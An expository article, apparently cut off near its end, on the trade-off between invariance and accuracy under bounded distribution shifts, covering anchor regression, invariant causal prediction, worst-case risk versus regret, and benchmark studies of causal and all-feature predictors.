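# Balancing invariance and accuracy when distribution shifts are bounded

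## Why avoiding unstable features can cost accuracy

A predictive model estimates a target, such as a patient's risk of dying in hospital, from features such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results. Its developers fit it to training data and then use it in other settings, such as another hospital, a later year or a different population. A distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the data on which the model is used. After a shift, some relations in the training data still hold and others do not, so many papers in statistics and machine learning recommend models that rely only on relations that hold everywhere.

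Following that recommendation can reduce accuracy, because a relation that may change is often still informative. If it changes only slightly, a model that ignores it will predict worse than one that uses it. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2019) observe in *Anchor regression* that real perturbations are seldom arbitrarily large, and that full protection against arbitrarily large ones worsens predictions on data that have shifted moderately or not at all. When shifts are limited in size, the problem is to decide how much accuracy to give up for how much protection.

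### Environments, mechanisms and hidden confounders

An environment is a setting in which data follow a single distribution. Bühlmann (2020), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, gives the examples of ten countries and of consecutive blocks of time in economic data. The environments that matter for prediction include both the observed ones and unobserved ones, such as the other countries of the world or future economic conditions. In medicine, the hospital is often the natural choice of environment. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (2025) treats separate intensive-care datasets as environments.

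A mechanism is the process that produces one variable from its causes. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello et al., 2021) gives the example of weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The two countries have different mixes of altitudes, so the joint distribution of altitude and temperature differs between them. The distribution of temperature at a given altitude is nearly the same in both, because the same physics produces it. The distribution of altitude at a given temperature is less robust, since it depends on how many high stations a country has. According to the paper, a change in distribution always comes from a change in at least one mechanism.

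A feature is stable if its relation to the target is the same in every environment considered, and unstable if that relation may differ. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (Eastwood et al., 2023) illustrates the difference with a well-known dataset of coloured digits, where the task is to tell low digits (0 to 4) from high ones (5 to 9). Each label is flipped with probability 0.25, so a digit's shape gives the right label 75% of the time in every environment. Each digit is also coloured red or green in a way that predicts the label better than shape does, but the relation between colour and label changes between environments. A classifier that uses only shape is invariant, but its accuracy stays at 75% even in an environment where colour would have predicted the label very accurately.

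Colour was unstable there by design, but in observational data instability often comes from a hidden confounder, an unmeasured common cause of the features and the target. For example, the number of storks in a European country is a reasonable predictor of its birth rate, and Schölkopf and colleagues suggest that economic development might influence both. Storks remain useful for prediction as long as the hidden cause affects both quantities in the same way. If a conservation programme doubles the stork population, a model that uses storks will predict too many births.

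### A small example in numbers

Rothenhäusler and colleagues use a model with one feature X, one target Y and one hidden confounder H. A further variable A marks where the training data differ. One interpretation, adapted from their paper, is that X and Y are the activities of two genes, H is the activity of a third, unmeasured gene that regulates both, and A is one of two experimental batches. The equations in training are:

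- A = +1 or −1, with equal probability
- X = A + H + U
- Y = X + 2H + V

H and the noise terms U and V are independent, each normal with mean 0 and variance 1. At deployment, a fixed number t, called the shift, replaces A, so X = t + H + U. Everything else stays the same.

This example compares two predictors of the form "slope times X". The first is ordinary least squares (OLS), the linear predictor with the smallest mean squared error on the training distribution. Its slope is the covariance of X and Y divided by the variance of X. The variance of X is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, and the covariance is the variance of X plus twice the covariance of X and H, or 3 + 2 = 5. The slope is therefore 5/3, or about 1.67.

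The second is the causal predictor, which uses the coefficient that X has in the equation for Y, namely 1. This is the amount by which Y would rise if someone raised X by one unit and left H alone. An analyst who cannot see H can still recover it here, because A moves X without touching H or V: a unit of A raises X by 1 and Y by 1, and the ratio of the two effects is 1. (Economists know this as the instrumental variables method.)

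The hidden confounder H accounts for the entire gap of 2/3 between the slopes. In training, the best linear prediction of H from X is X/3. Since H enters Y with a coefficient of 2, OLS adds 2X/3 to the causal effect of X, while the causal predictor omits this term. The OLS coefficient of this single feature therefore combines a fixed causal effect with an unstable part that depends on how much of the variation in X comes from H.

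For any slope b, the prediction error after a shift is

Y − bX = (1 − b)t + (3 − b)H + (1 − b)U + V,

and because H, U and V are independent with variance 1, the mean squared error is

(1 − b)²t² + (3 − b)² + (1 − b)² + 1.

The causal predictor (b = 1) has an error of 4 + 1 = 5 whatever the shift, because the terms in t and U vanish. OLS (b = 5/3) has an error of 29/9 + 4t²/9. The training data mix t = +1 and t = −1, so t² = 1 and the training error is about 3.67 for OLS, compared with 5 for the causal predictor. The two errors are equal when 4t²/9 = 16/9, or |t| = 2, and OLS is more accurate for any smaller |t|.

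| Size of shift, \|t\| | Error of OLS (slope 5/3) | Error of causal predictor (slope 1) | Best slope for that shift | Error of best slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.22 | 5 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 (training) | 3.67 | 5 | 1.67 | 3.67 |
| 2 | 5.00 | 5 | 1.33 | 4.33 |
| 3 | 7.22 | 5 | 1.18 | 4.64 |
| 5 | 14.33 | 5 | 1.07 | 4.85 |

When A pushes X up by t, the OLS prediction rises by 5t/3, but Y rises only by t. The excess of 2t/3 is the allowance for a change in H that did not happen, and squaring it gives the term 4t²/9. This term adds less error than the information about H removes when t is small, but far more when t is large, and it grows without limit as t increases.

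At |t| = 2, OLS and the causal predictor both have an error of 5, while a slope of 4/3 has an error of 4.33. Someone who expected shifts of about that size would do better with that slope than with either standard predictor.

The causal predictor's constant error of 5 also depends on where the shift acts. If A stays as in training and the mean of H moves by s instead, the causal predictor's error is 5 + 4s², while that of OLS is 11/3 + 16s²/9, which is smaller for every s. In a related case from Rothenhäusler and colleagues, where the shift acts on the hidden confounder, the causal predictor also does worse than OLS at every shift strength they plot. The causal predictor protects only against changes in how X is generated. *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues, 2026) accordingly treats robustness and causality as separate goals, with causal interpretation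 as the stronger property that needs further assumptions.

### Dropping a whole feature

With several features, the same trade-off becomes a choice about which ones to keep. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, argue that predicting from causal features alone loses accuracy when some causes of the target are unmeasured. Non-causal features can stand in for those missing causes. For example, a laboratory value that does not cause an outcome may still reflect a physiological state that does, and it remains useful until a hospital changes how it takes the measurement.

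Their example has two causes of Y, observed C₂ and unobserved C₁, with Y = C₁ + C₂ + noise. A third variable, X = C₁ − C₂ + noise, has no effect on Y but reflects C₁. All causes and noises have variance 1. When trained without any shift, a predictor that uses C₂ alone has an error of 2, and one that uses both C₂ and X has an error of 1.5, because X + C₂ is a noisy measurement of C₁.

If X gains extra noise with variance d² at deployment, the error with X becomes 1.5 + d²/4 and the error without it stays at 2, so dropping X is better once d² exceeds 2. If instead the mean of C₁ moves by d, the error without X rises to 2 + d², but the error with X rises only to 1.5 + d²/4. In this second case, the non-causal feature X becomes more valuable as the shift grows because it reflects part of the change in C₁. Deciding whether to keep X therefore requires knowing which mechanism changed as well as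 the size of the shift.

Some evidence for this loss of accuracy comes from outside constructed examples. Zuo and Wang report that predictors restricted to causal or invariant features frequently fail to beat predictors that use all features, even when the test environments differ a lot from the training ones. *Human Heterogeneity Invariant Stress Sensing* (2025) reports a small direct test of a model that used only the 257 features that showed no significant difference in comparisons between groups of participants. The model was trained on the control group and generalised poorly to people with opioid use disorder. The paper suggests that the selection may have discarded features that varied but were informative. However, the test is weak evidence against invariance as defined above, since a feature can have the same distribution in every group while its relation to stress differs. *GRIT*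 (2025), a study of robustness to distribution shift, notes more generally that unstable features can help predict labels in the training environment, and that removing them may reduce accuracy there.

### Worst-case risk and regret

Whether a loss of accuracy is worth accepting depends on how one scores a predictor across environments. The most common score is worst-case risk, the largest expected error over a stated set of distributions. In the running example, the causal predictor is optimal over all shifts t, with a worst-case error of 5, while OLS has an infinite worst-case error. If shifts are limited to |t| ≤ 1, however, OLS is optimal. Its slope suits shifts of the size found in the training data, and training data with a wider spread in A would have produced a slope closer to 1.

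Calling a method "robust" therefore means little without specifying the test distributions. *Causality and Generalizability* (Jakobsen, 2021) defines distributional robustness only with respect to a particular class of them. Enlarging this class to cover rare, large shifts can reduce accuracy on the common environments, as *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts* (Londschien, 2026) points out.

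An environment where no predictor could do well can dominate worst-case risk. Regret corrects for this by subtracting the error of the best predictor for each environment. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) gives a simple example where the two measures rank predictors differently. The task is to guess a number under squared error, and the only allowed guesses are 0.3 and 0.6. In the first environment the number is always 0.1. In the second it is 0 or 1 with equal probability.

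| | Guess 0.3 | Guess 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Error in first environment | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Error in second environment | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Worst-case risk | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Worst-case regret | 0.03 | 0.21 |

Minimising worst-case risk leads to choosing 0.6, which gives a 0.03 improvement in an environment that is mostly noise. Minimising regret leads to choosing 0.3, which is nearly as good there and much better in the first environment. Agarwal and Zhang also construct a case in which minimising regret more than doubles the error in one environment for a negligible gain in the other, and they consider worst-case risk the more sensible guide in that case.

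The shift limit above which the causal predictor does better than OLS also depends on whether they are scored by risk or regret. The last columns of the first table show regret relative to the best slope. At t = 0, it is 2 for the causal predictor and 0.22 for OLS. If shifts can be any size up to T, the causal predictor has lower worst-case risk than OLS once T exceeds 2. But OLS has lower worst-case regret until T reaches about 2.75, because regret also includes the accuracy that the causal predictor loses when no shift occurs.

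### Four positions

The first position, full invariance, is to use only relations that stay the same in every environment considered. In the running example, this gives a slope of 1 and an error of 5 under every shift in X. The second is to use every feature and minimise average error on the pooled training data, which gives a slope of 5/3 and the smallest error as long as shifts stay near the size seen in training. The third, partial stability, is to limit the dependence on changeable relations without eliminating it. Anchor regression, for example, gives slopes between 1 and 5/3, and *Regularizing towards Causal Invariance* (Oberst et al., 2021) likewise aims to protect against shifts of a given strength rather than arbitrary ones. The fourth, which Eastwood and colleagues defend, is to keep the stable relation fixed and relearn the unstable one at deployment, using data from the new environment.

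In this example, a modeller would have no reason to prefer the causal slope to OLS if shifts in X were certain to stay below 2, and no reason to accept OLS if the shifts had no limit. The four positions differ on which shifts to expect and how much a modeller can learn about them from the environments already seen.

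## The case for full invariance

If nobody can say how large the shift t in the running example might be, only the causal slope of 1 has a bounded error. A modeller who wants a guarantee for shifts of any size therefore has to choose that slope, even though OLS does better when shifts are small.

### The worst-case argument

The same result holds for any number of features. Suppose that Y is a linear function of its causes plus noise, and that deployment may involve any intervention on the features but none on the target. An intervention replaces the mechanism that produces a variable, for example by fixing the variable at some value. Under these conditions, as Rothenhäusler and colleagues explain, the causal coefficients are the vector b that minimises

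max over F of E_F[(Y − b·X)²],

where F ranges over all the distributions that such interventions can produce. Bühlmann describes the conditions on F informally: a change of environment must not act on Y directly, and it must not alter the mechanism that links X to Y.

Let β be the vector of causal coefficients. The prediction error Y − β·X is the noise in the equation for Y, including the effect of any hidden confounder. In the running example, this noise is 2H + V, with variance 5. Interventions on the features do not change the noise, so the causal predictor has the same mean squared error, σ², in every environment.

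Any predictor that uses another vector b has an infinite worst-case error. When an intervention draws every feature at random with mean zero, independently of everything else, the prediction error is the noise plus (β − b)·X. These two terms are independent, so the mean squared error is σ² plus a positive amount that grows without limit as the intervention spreads the features over a wider range.

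The first step fails if the shift acts on the hidden confounder. The second step requires interventions of unlimited strength, so someone who rules them out has no reason to accept the conclusion.

Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, prove a version that needs no causal assumptions. They take a subset S of the features for which the distribution of Y given S is the same in all training environments. Among all deployment distributions that preserve this relation, the least-squares predictor based on S alone has the smallest worst-case error. This is because the other features are pure noise under one of these distributions, so no predictor can do better there than the one based on S. In their linear model, that predictor has the same error under all of these distributions.

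A modeller can use training data to test whether the relation between S and Y was the same in past environments, but not whether it will hold in the next one. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues call it a strong assumption that the relation will hold, but they believe no nontrivial guarantee for an unseen environment is possible without something like it.

### Two procedures for finding stable features

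These theorems help only a modeller who already knows the causal coefficients or an invariant subset. Bühlmann credits the economist Trygve Haavelmo with observing in 1943 that causal relations are invariant. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) reversed the reasoning in *Causal inference using invariant prediction* and used invariance to look for causes. They assume that for some set of features, S*, a linear model of Y has the same coefficients and noise distribution in every environment, and that the noise is independent of the features in S*. The direct causes of Y form such a set if no intervention acts on Y and no hidden confounder affects it.

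Their procedure, invariant causal prediction, has three steps:

1. For every subset of the features, including the empty one, regress Y on that subset using the pooled data.
2. Test whether the residuals have the same mean and variance in every environment, and reject the subset if they do not.
3. Keep only the features that appear in every subset that passed.

Peters and colleagues also give a slower test, which fits the regression without one environment and then checks its predictions there.

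If each test has significance level α, then with probability at least 1 − α every feature the procedure keeps belongs to S*. This holds because the test wrongly rejects S* with probability at most α, and whenever S* passes, any feature common to all the passing subsets must be in S*. The modeller does not need to know which variables the interventions affected. If the environments are too similar to identify the causes, the procedure keeps fewer features. With a single environment it keeps none, because the empty set passes.

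This caution suits causal discovery better than prediction. In Zuo and Wang's example from the previous section, Y has an observed cause C₂ and an unobserved cause C₁, and X reflects C₁. Suppose all variables are normally distributed and two training environments differ only in how noisy X is. The best way to combine C₂ and X differs between the environments, so the two together fail the test. C₂ alone passes, but so does the empty set, because Y has the same distribution in both environments. Invariant causal prediction keeps only features common to all passing subsets, so it keeps nothing here, although C₂ is a stable predictor. A third environment with a different mean for C₂ would leave C₂ alone as the only passing subset.

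Rojas-Carulla and colleagues run a similar search, but among the subsets whose residuals have the same distribution in all training environments, they choose the one with the smallest error on validation data. In the example this is C₂, with an error of 2, compared with 3 for the empty set. If all the training environments are identical, their method uses every feature, while invariant causal prediction uses none. The selected subset may include features that do not cause Y, as long as the subset's relation to Y was stable in training.

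Neither procedure finds the causal slope in the running example, where the two environments are A = +1 and A = −1. The best prediction of Y from X is 2X − 1 when A = +1 and 2X + 1 when A = −1, so the residuals of a pooled regression have different means and X fails the test. The empty set also fails, because the mean of Y is +1 in one environment and −1 in the other. The difference Y − X has the same distribution in both, so the slope of 1 is invariant. But ordinary regression on selected features cannot recover it, because the hidden confounder biases the regression. Peters and colleagues mostly assume that no hidden confounder affects the target, and discuss instrumental variables separately.

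Dropping a feature is also a crude way to remove an unstable relation, because it discards any stable information the feature carries. Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria (2019), in *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions*, show that a modeller who knows more about the causal structure can be more selective. Using the causal effect of X instead of its regression coefficient, as with the slope of 1, removes only the influences on X. Subtracting one known influence from a feature removes a single relation and keeps the rest. However, training data do not always contain enough information to estimate these corrections.

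### Constant error and what it costs

Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that in linear models with normally distributed variables, a stable predictor has the same mean squared error in every environment. Such a predictor relies on a distribution of Y given some features that does not change between environments. Its error is the average variance of Y given those features. For jointly normal variables, that variance is the same whatever values the features take, so the error does not change when the distribution of the features does.

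Outside this setting, the error can change even when the relation between features and outcome stays the same. For example, if outcomes are harder to predict for older patients, the error will rise in a hospital with more of them.

A stable predictor loses more accuracy when the relation it ignores is stronger. Suppose that Y = X + noise and that Y causes Z, with Z = cY + noise. X and both noise terms are independent and normal with variance 1, and only c changes between environments. A predictor that uses X alone has an error of 1 everywhere. One that also uses Z, and is fitted to the current value of c, has an error of 1/(1 + c²), because Z carries information about the noise in Y. The table also includes a predictor that uses Z but was fitted where c was 3.

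| c at deployment | X only | X and Z, trained at c = 3 | X and Z, with the current c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| −3 | 1 | 6.94 | 0.10 |

Ignoring Z does not increase the error when c is 0, because Z then contains no information about Y, but it multiplies the error by ten when c is 3. Subbaswamy and colleagues prove more generally that the stable predictor matches the best possible one when the unstable coefficients are zero. They also prove that if there is a single unstable relation and the best predictor uses it, that predictor's error approaches zero as the relation gets stronger, while the stable predictor's error does not change.

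The predictor trained at c = 3 is more accurate than the stable one when c is between about 0.92 and 5.41. Outside that interval it is less accurate, and if the relation reverses, its error is almost seven times the stable predictor's.

Rojas-Carulla and colleagues show that invariance can also reduce average error. They analyse a similar model in which each environment draws its own c at random. If c has a mean of zero, the stable predictor's average error over new environments is never higher than that of pooled least squares. If the mean is not zero, they guarantee this only when the variance of c exceeds a threshold that depends on the mean. A feature may therefore be worth using even if its relation to the target varies in strength, as long as the relation usually has the same sign.

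### Bike rentals and safety-critical uses

Subbaswamy and colleagues tested the trade-off on a public dataset of 17,379 hourly records of bicycle rentals over two years. The models predicted the square root of the number of rentals from temperature, "feels like" temperature, humidity and wind speed. The researchers treated the four seasons as environments and trained on each season in turn, with 100 random splits into training and test data. One random forest (an average of many decision trees) used all four features, and another used only humidity and wind speed, a subset they found with the method of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues.

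| Mean squared error | All features | Stable features |
|---|---|---|
| Training season, held-out data (median) | 37 | 41 |
| Other seasons (average) | 51 | 58 |
| Other seasons (range from lowest to highest) | 105 | 35 |

The model with all features was more accurate in the season it came from and, on average, in the other seasons. But its error varied three times as much between target environments, and in the worst cases it was very inaccurate.

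The comparison favours the stable model because Subbaswamy and colleagues selected its features using held-out data from all four seasons, including the ones they then used as targets, and reported the subset that did best on a holdout set. A developer who had not yet seen the target environment could not have done this. The researchers also suspect that the mechanism behind the rentals changed between seasons, which would violate the assumption that this mechanism stays fixed. So the test supports the claim that stable features reduce variation in error, but it gives little indication of how well someone could pick those features in advance.

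Subbaswamy and colleagues conclude that the value of stability depends on how concerned one is about large shifts, and suggest that guarding against the worst case may make more sense in safety-critical domains. Their simulation with different priors over environments supports this conclusion. One of their examples is a model of pneumonia deaths that Rich Caruana and others described in 2015. The model learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die, because the hospital tended to send them straight to intensive care. But the model was meant to help decide whom to admit. It would have underestimated the risk for asthma patients who had not yet received that care, and the hospital might have sent them home.

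This example supports full invariance well because the training data contained no sign of how large the shift would be. All the patients came from a hospital with a single admission policy, so the association with asthma would have looked reliable in any held-out sample. A developer who cannot bound the shift cannot estimate the deployment error of a model that uses such an association. In a linear Gaussian model, a truly stable predictor should have the same error at deployment as on the training data. When mistakes can kill people and may take months to notice, it is reasonable to accept a known loss of accuracy to avoid an unknown and possibly much larger one.

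### Too few environments

The safety argument depends on the developer correctly identifying the stable relations. According to Bühlmann, this is typically impossible for causal features unless the data include very many environments or satisfy special assumptions, such as particular kinds of nonlinearity.

With few environments, invariant causal prediction keeps too few variables, and often none. The search for the most accurate invariant subset can keep variables whose relation to the target is not invariant, because that relation may happen to look the same in the environments at hand. If several subsets pass and only some of them will remain invariant at deployment, the developer cannot identify those from the training data.

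Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) illustrate how this happens with a small example in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*. X₁ causes Y, and Y causes X₂. The effect of Y on X₂ is 0.5 in one environment and 2 in another. Yet regressing Y on X₂ gives a slope of 0.4 in both, because the relation is stronger in the second environment but X₂ also varies more there. An analyst who had only these two environments and compared only slopes would accept X₂ as stable, but in a third environment with an effect of 1, the slope would be 0.5. Comparing the residual variances as well, as Peters and colleagues do, would reveal the change between the first two environments, where they are 0.8 and 0.2.

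### A hard search problem

Even with enough environments, finding an invariant subset can take too long. Searching all subsets of p features requires 2^p regressions, which is 16 for the four weather variables in the bicycle data, about a million for 20 features and about 10³⁰ for 100.

Gu and colleagues prove that no efficient method can avoid this difficulty in every case, unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. They study the problem of deciding whether any subset of features has the same nonzero regression coefficients in two environments. They show that it is NP-hard even if the analyst knows all the covariances exactly, as if the data were unlimited. An algorithm that always solved it in time polynomial in the number of features would also give a fast solution to every problem whose solutions are quick to check, which the conjecture rules out.

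The proof by Gu and colleagues translates a standard logic puzzle into a regression problem. The puzzle has k clauses, each listing three conditions, at least one of which must be true. There are seven ways to satisfy a clause. The regression has one feature for each way to satisfy each clause, plus one extra, which makes 7k + 1 features in total. In the first environment, the features are uncorrelated and all have a coefficient of 1. In the second, features that stand for contradictory choices are correlated. A subset of features keeps its coefficients in both environments only if it contains the extra feature and one feature per clause, with no contradictions, so any such subset is a solution to the puzzle.

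The problem is still hard when only one invariant subset exists, when most features are uncorrelated with each other, and when the analyst requires the noise to be invariant too. Accepting an approximate answer doesn't make it easier, because a fast method that always came close to an invariant solution would also solve the puzzle. Searching for invariance is therefore harder than searching for a regression with few features, where fast approximate methods usually predict reasonably well.

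However, this is a worst-case result, and typical datasets may be easier than the constructed ones. Extra assumptions can also remove the problem. In the running example, an analyst who knows that A affects Y only through X can calculate the causal slope from a single ratio.

### A relaxation

In response to their own result, Gu and colleagues propose a method that examines only small subsets. For each feature, it takes every subset of at most k features that includes that feature, and measures how much the best linear prediction from the subset varies between environments. The smallest of these values is the feature's instability score. With 100 features and k = 2, the method examines only 5,050 subsets in total.

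The method then fits a least-squares regression to the pooled data, penalizing the absolute size of each coefficient in proportion to its instability score. A feature that belongs to a small invariant subset has a score of zero and is not penalized. With no weight on the penalty, the result is OLS. As the weight increases, the coefficients of unstable features shrink, and with enough weight the method recovers the causal coefficients. This recovery requires that every causal feature belong to some invariant subset of at most k features and that the environments differ enough to expose the unstable features. Otherwise, the penalty may also shrink the coefficient of a causal feature.

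At intermediate penalty weights, the method protects against limited shifts. It maximises the variance explained in the worst case, if each feature's covariance with Y can shift by at most the penalty weight times the feature's instability score. It therefore protects more against shifts in features that varied more in training. Full invariance is one extreme of the method, but a developer can choose a lower weight.

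Gu and colleagues tested it with k = 2 on stock returns and climate data, and chose the penalty using a separate validation period. For the stocks, they predicted the daily returns of two property companies from the returns of the other companies in the S&P 100 and the previous day's returns. They trained on two periods of 100 days and scored each method by its worst R² over four later periods. A negative R² means a method predicted worse than one that ignores all the features. Their method scored 0.13 for one company and 0.05 for the other, while anchor regression with a penalty on coefficient size scored −0.20 and −0.02.

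The climate results were closer. The training data came from 1950 and 2000, and the test data from 2020. For air temperature, their method had a mean squared error of 3.78, compared with 3.92 for the lasso, which is least squares with a penalty on coefficient size and does not distinguish between environments. This difference is smaller than the standard deviation of either method's error over 100 random samples of the training data, although their method also had the lowest average error on the other three climate variables. Causal Dantzig, which estimates causal coefficients by comparing environments, had an error of 4.37 for air temperature and did worse than the lasso on all four variables.

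## The case for using every feature

The simplest alternative to searching for stable features is to pool the data from all training environments and fit the most accurate model. Machine-learning researchers call this empirical risk minimisation, and in the running example it gives OLS. Its defenders accept the worst-case theorem but doubt that real shifts meet its conditions. In that example, OLS beats the causal predictor when shifts in X are below 2, twice the size seen in training, or when the shift acts on the hidden confounder. If most real shifts are of these two kinds, avoiding unstable features reduces accuracy with no benefit.

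### Sixteen prediction tasks

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this on 16 classification tasks about people, including income, unemployment, voting, diabetes and hospital readmission. Each dataset came with predefined environments, such as groups defined by race for diabetes.

They sorted the features by hand, using published research and the advice of a medical practitioner:

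- Causal features almost certainly affect the target, and an effect in the other direction is hard to argue. For diabetes these include education and former smoking.
- Arguably causal features include all of the causal ones, plus those that may also be affected by the target and those whose effect is plausible but uncertain. Obesity is an example, because insulin treatment can increase weight.
- Anti-causal features are effects of the target, such as high blood pressure in people with diabetes.

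For each feature set, Nastl and Hardt trained a range of models, from tree ensembles to neural networks, and tuned them using only data from the training environments. They then measured accuracy on held-out data from those environments and from new ones. The main results came from about 42,000 models.

| Result | Tasks |
|---|---|
| All features gave the highest accuracy in both training and new environments, within error bars | 16 of 16 |
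| Models with only causal features mostly predicted the commonest label | 7 of 16 |
| Accuracy fell significantly less in new environments with all features than with causal ones | 7 of 16 |
| The fall was indistinguishable between all features and arguably causal ones | 15 of 16 |
| Adding anti-causal features to causal ones improved accuracy in new environments | 5 of 5 |

The third row is the strongest evidence against causal predictors, whose accuracy supporters of invariance expect to be lower but steadier. Accuracy fell clearly less with causal features in only one task, hospital mortality, where the models achieved this by predicting the most common label.

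The last row is surprising because anti-causal features alone did extremely badly in the new environments of two tasks. But the previous section's example, where Y causes Z, can produce the same result as the last row, because using Z reduces the error as long as its relation to Y changes only moderately.

Nastl and Hardt suggest one reason why using every feature works. Suppose environments differ only in how common each combination of feature values is, while the probability of the outcome for a given combination stays the same. The best classifier in one environment is then the best in all of them, and a flexible model with enough data will come close to it. The full set of features is then invariant, so dropping any of them only loses information.

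They also question whether causal relations are stable. For example, smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but improved them much less in California. A causal effect that depends on local conditions can change between environments, just as a non-causal association can.

### Problems with sorting features by hand

The sizes of the feature sets make these results harder to interpret. For hospital mortality, Nastl and Hardt classed five of 7,491 features as causal, so the comparison mostly measures how much information the other features carry. The arguably causal sets, by contrast, contain more than 80% of the features in seven tasks, including 39 of 40 for sepsis, so they could hardly perform very differently from the full set. Neither comparison isolates the effect of removing unstable features while keeping the rest.

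A short list of causes may not be stable either, because the relation between the listed causes and the target can change if the list omits a cause whose distribution differs between environments. Nastl and Hardt acknowledge that their strict rule may exclude real causes and that hidden confounders may affect the features they kept. Their results therefore count against choosing causal features by expert judgement more than against invariance itself. This is still a serious practical objection, since developers often have only expert judgement to rely on.

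Accuracy is also a coarse measure because it depends only on which side of a threshold a prediction falls. A model can estimate a patient's risk at 10% when it is really 40% without losing any accuracy. In the diabetes task, all the plotted accuracies in the new environment lie between roughly 82% and 84%, so the predictors are hard to tell apart. Nastl and Hardt reached the same conclusions with balanced accuracy, which gives both classes equal weight, but that also depends on a threshold.

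They say that their findings do not contradict the theory, and their simulations confirm that causal features do best after a strong shift. They argue that common tabular datasets do not contain such shifts, and that supporters of causal methods should now produce real datasets where those methods succeed.

### Tuned baselines on image data

Researchers had already found a similar pattern in image recognition. Domain generalisation is the task of predicting well in environments absent from the training data. By 2020 researchers had developed many algorithms for it, but had tested them with different datasets, network architectures and ways of choosing settings. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) introduced a common testbed called DomainBed, with seven datasets and fourteen algorithms. Carefully implemented ordinary training matched the state of the art.

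They also argued that an algorithm is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. A developer who tunes an algorithm on the test environment uses information that would not be available before deployment. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) attributes most of the gains reported before DomainBed to inconsistent evaluation.

Some newer methods do better than ordinary training. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports results on PACS, a DomainBed dataset of photos, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. The table gives several methods' accuracy with each style in turn as the new environment.

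| Method | Average accuracy (%) | Accuracy on worst style (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 83.8 | 76.0 |
| IRM | 81.1 | 71.1 |
| CORAL | 83.5 | 76.6 |
| Fishr | 85.5 | 78.4 |
| SAGM | 86.4 | 80.7 |
| GMoE | 87.3 | 76.7 |

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) tries to learn a representation of the data for which the same classifier is best in every training environment. It does worse than ordinary training on both measures. Fishr, which penalises differences between environments in the variance of the training gradients, does somewhat better. GMoE has the highest average, but it combines several specialised networks, so its advantage may come from its architecture. It is also barely better than ordinary training on its worst style. A developer concerned about the worst case would choose SAGM, which looks for solutions that are insensitive to small changes in the model's weights.

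### Accuracy on the line

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found that models that were more accurate on the training distribution were usually also more accurate after a shift. This held across many models and several kinds of shift, including shifts in satellite and wildlife images. If unstable features often did harm, some models should gain accuracy on the training distribution and lose it elsewhere, but this was uncommon. The correlation was weaker for some artificial image corruptions and for tissue slides from different hospitals.

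This pattern became an argument for ordinary training, because a developer who improves accuracy on the training distribution can expect it to improve on other distributions too. But the pattern can also appear when models rely on unstable relations, as three slopes from the running example show.

| Slope | Training error | Error with no shift | Error at \|t\| = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
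| 4/3 | 4.00 | 3.89 | 6.67 |
| 5/3 | 3.67 | 3.22 | 14.33 |

With no shift at deployment, the models rank as they did in training, but the order reverses at a shift of 5. A benchmark with only small shifts would therefore show a positive correlation between training and deployment performance, even though the two steeper slopes both depend on the hidden confounder.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, make a general version of this objection. They derive the conditions under which a shift reveals a model's reliance on spurious features, meaning features that mislead the model because their relation to the target is unstable. Under these conditions, the positive correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy disappears. Most of the leading datasets they audited still showed this correlation,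 so they consider those datasets unsuitable for testing robustness to spurious features.

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a set of chest X-rays in which many images of collapsed lungs also showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube will score well on similar images but miss patients who have not yet been treated. A benchmark would need to include untreated patients to expose this problem. *Spawrious* (2023) makes a related criticism of DomainBed, whose datasets, apart from one of coloured digits, do not contain explicit spurious correlations between environments and labels.

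The objection undermines the use of these benchmarks as evidence that unstable features are harmless, but it does not establish how often those features do harm. Salaudeen and colleagues recommend datasets in which relying on spurious features lowers accuracy after the shift. These are sensible for comparing protective methods, but because they are selected for having such shifts, they cannot be used to estimate how common the shifts are. The older benchmarks cannot be used for this either, because they are not a random sample of deployments.

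A negative correlation can also have more than one cause. In experiments from *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), adding wrong labels to the training data turned a positive correlation negative for both coloured digits and satellite images. For the satellite images, the correlation stayed positive if training stopped before the model fitted the wrong labels. The harm from an unstable feature can therefore depend on label quality and training time as well as the shift.

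### Failures hidden by averages

A model can improve on average while getting much worse for a minority. Suppose its accuracy rises from 80% to 84% for 95% of patients and falls from 80% to 50% for the other 5%. Its average accuracy rises to 82.3%, so a benchmark that reports only the average would show an improvement.

In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for such groups in existing benchmarks. They trained several hundred to 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which test examples each model classified correctly. They then used an optimisation procedure to search for a subset of test examples on which models with higher accuracy on the training distribution did worse, and checked the result on models the search had not used.

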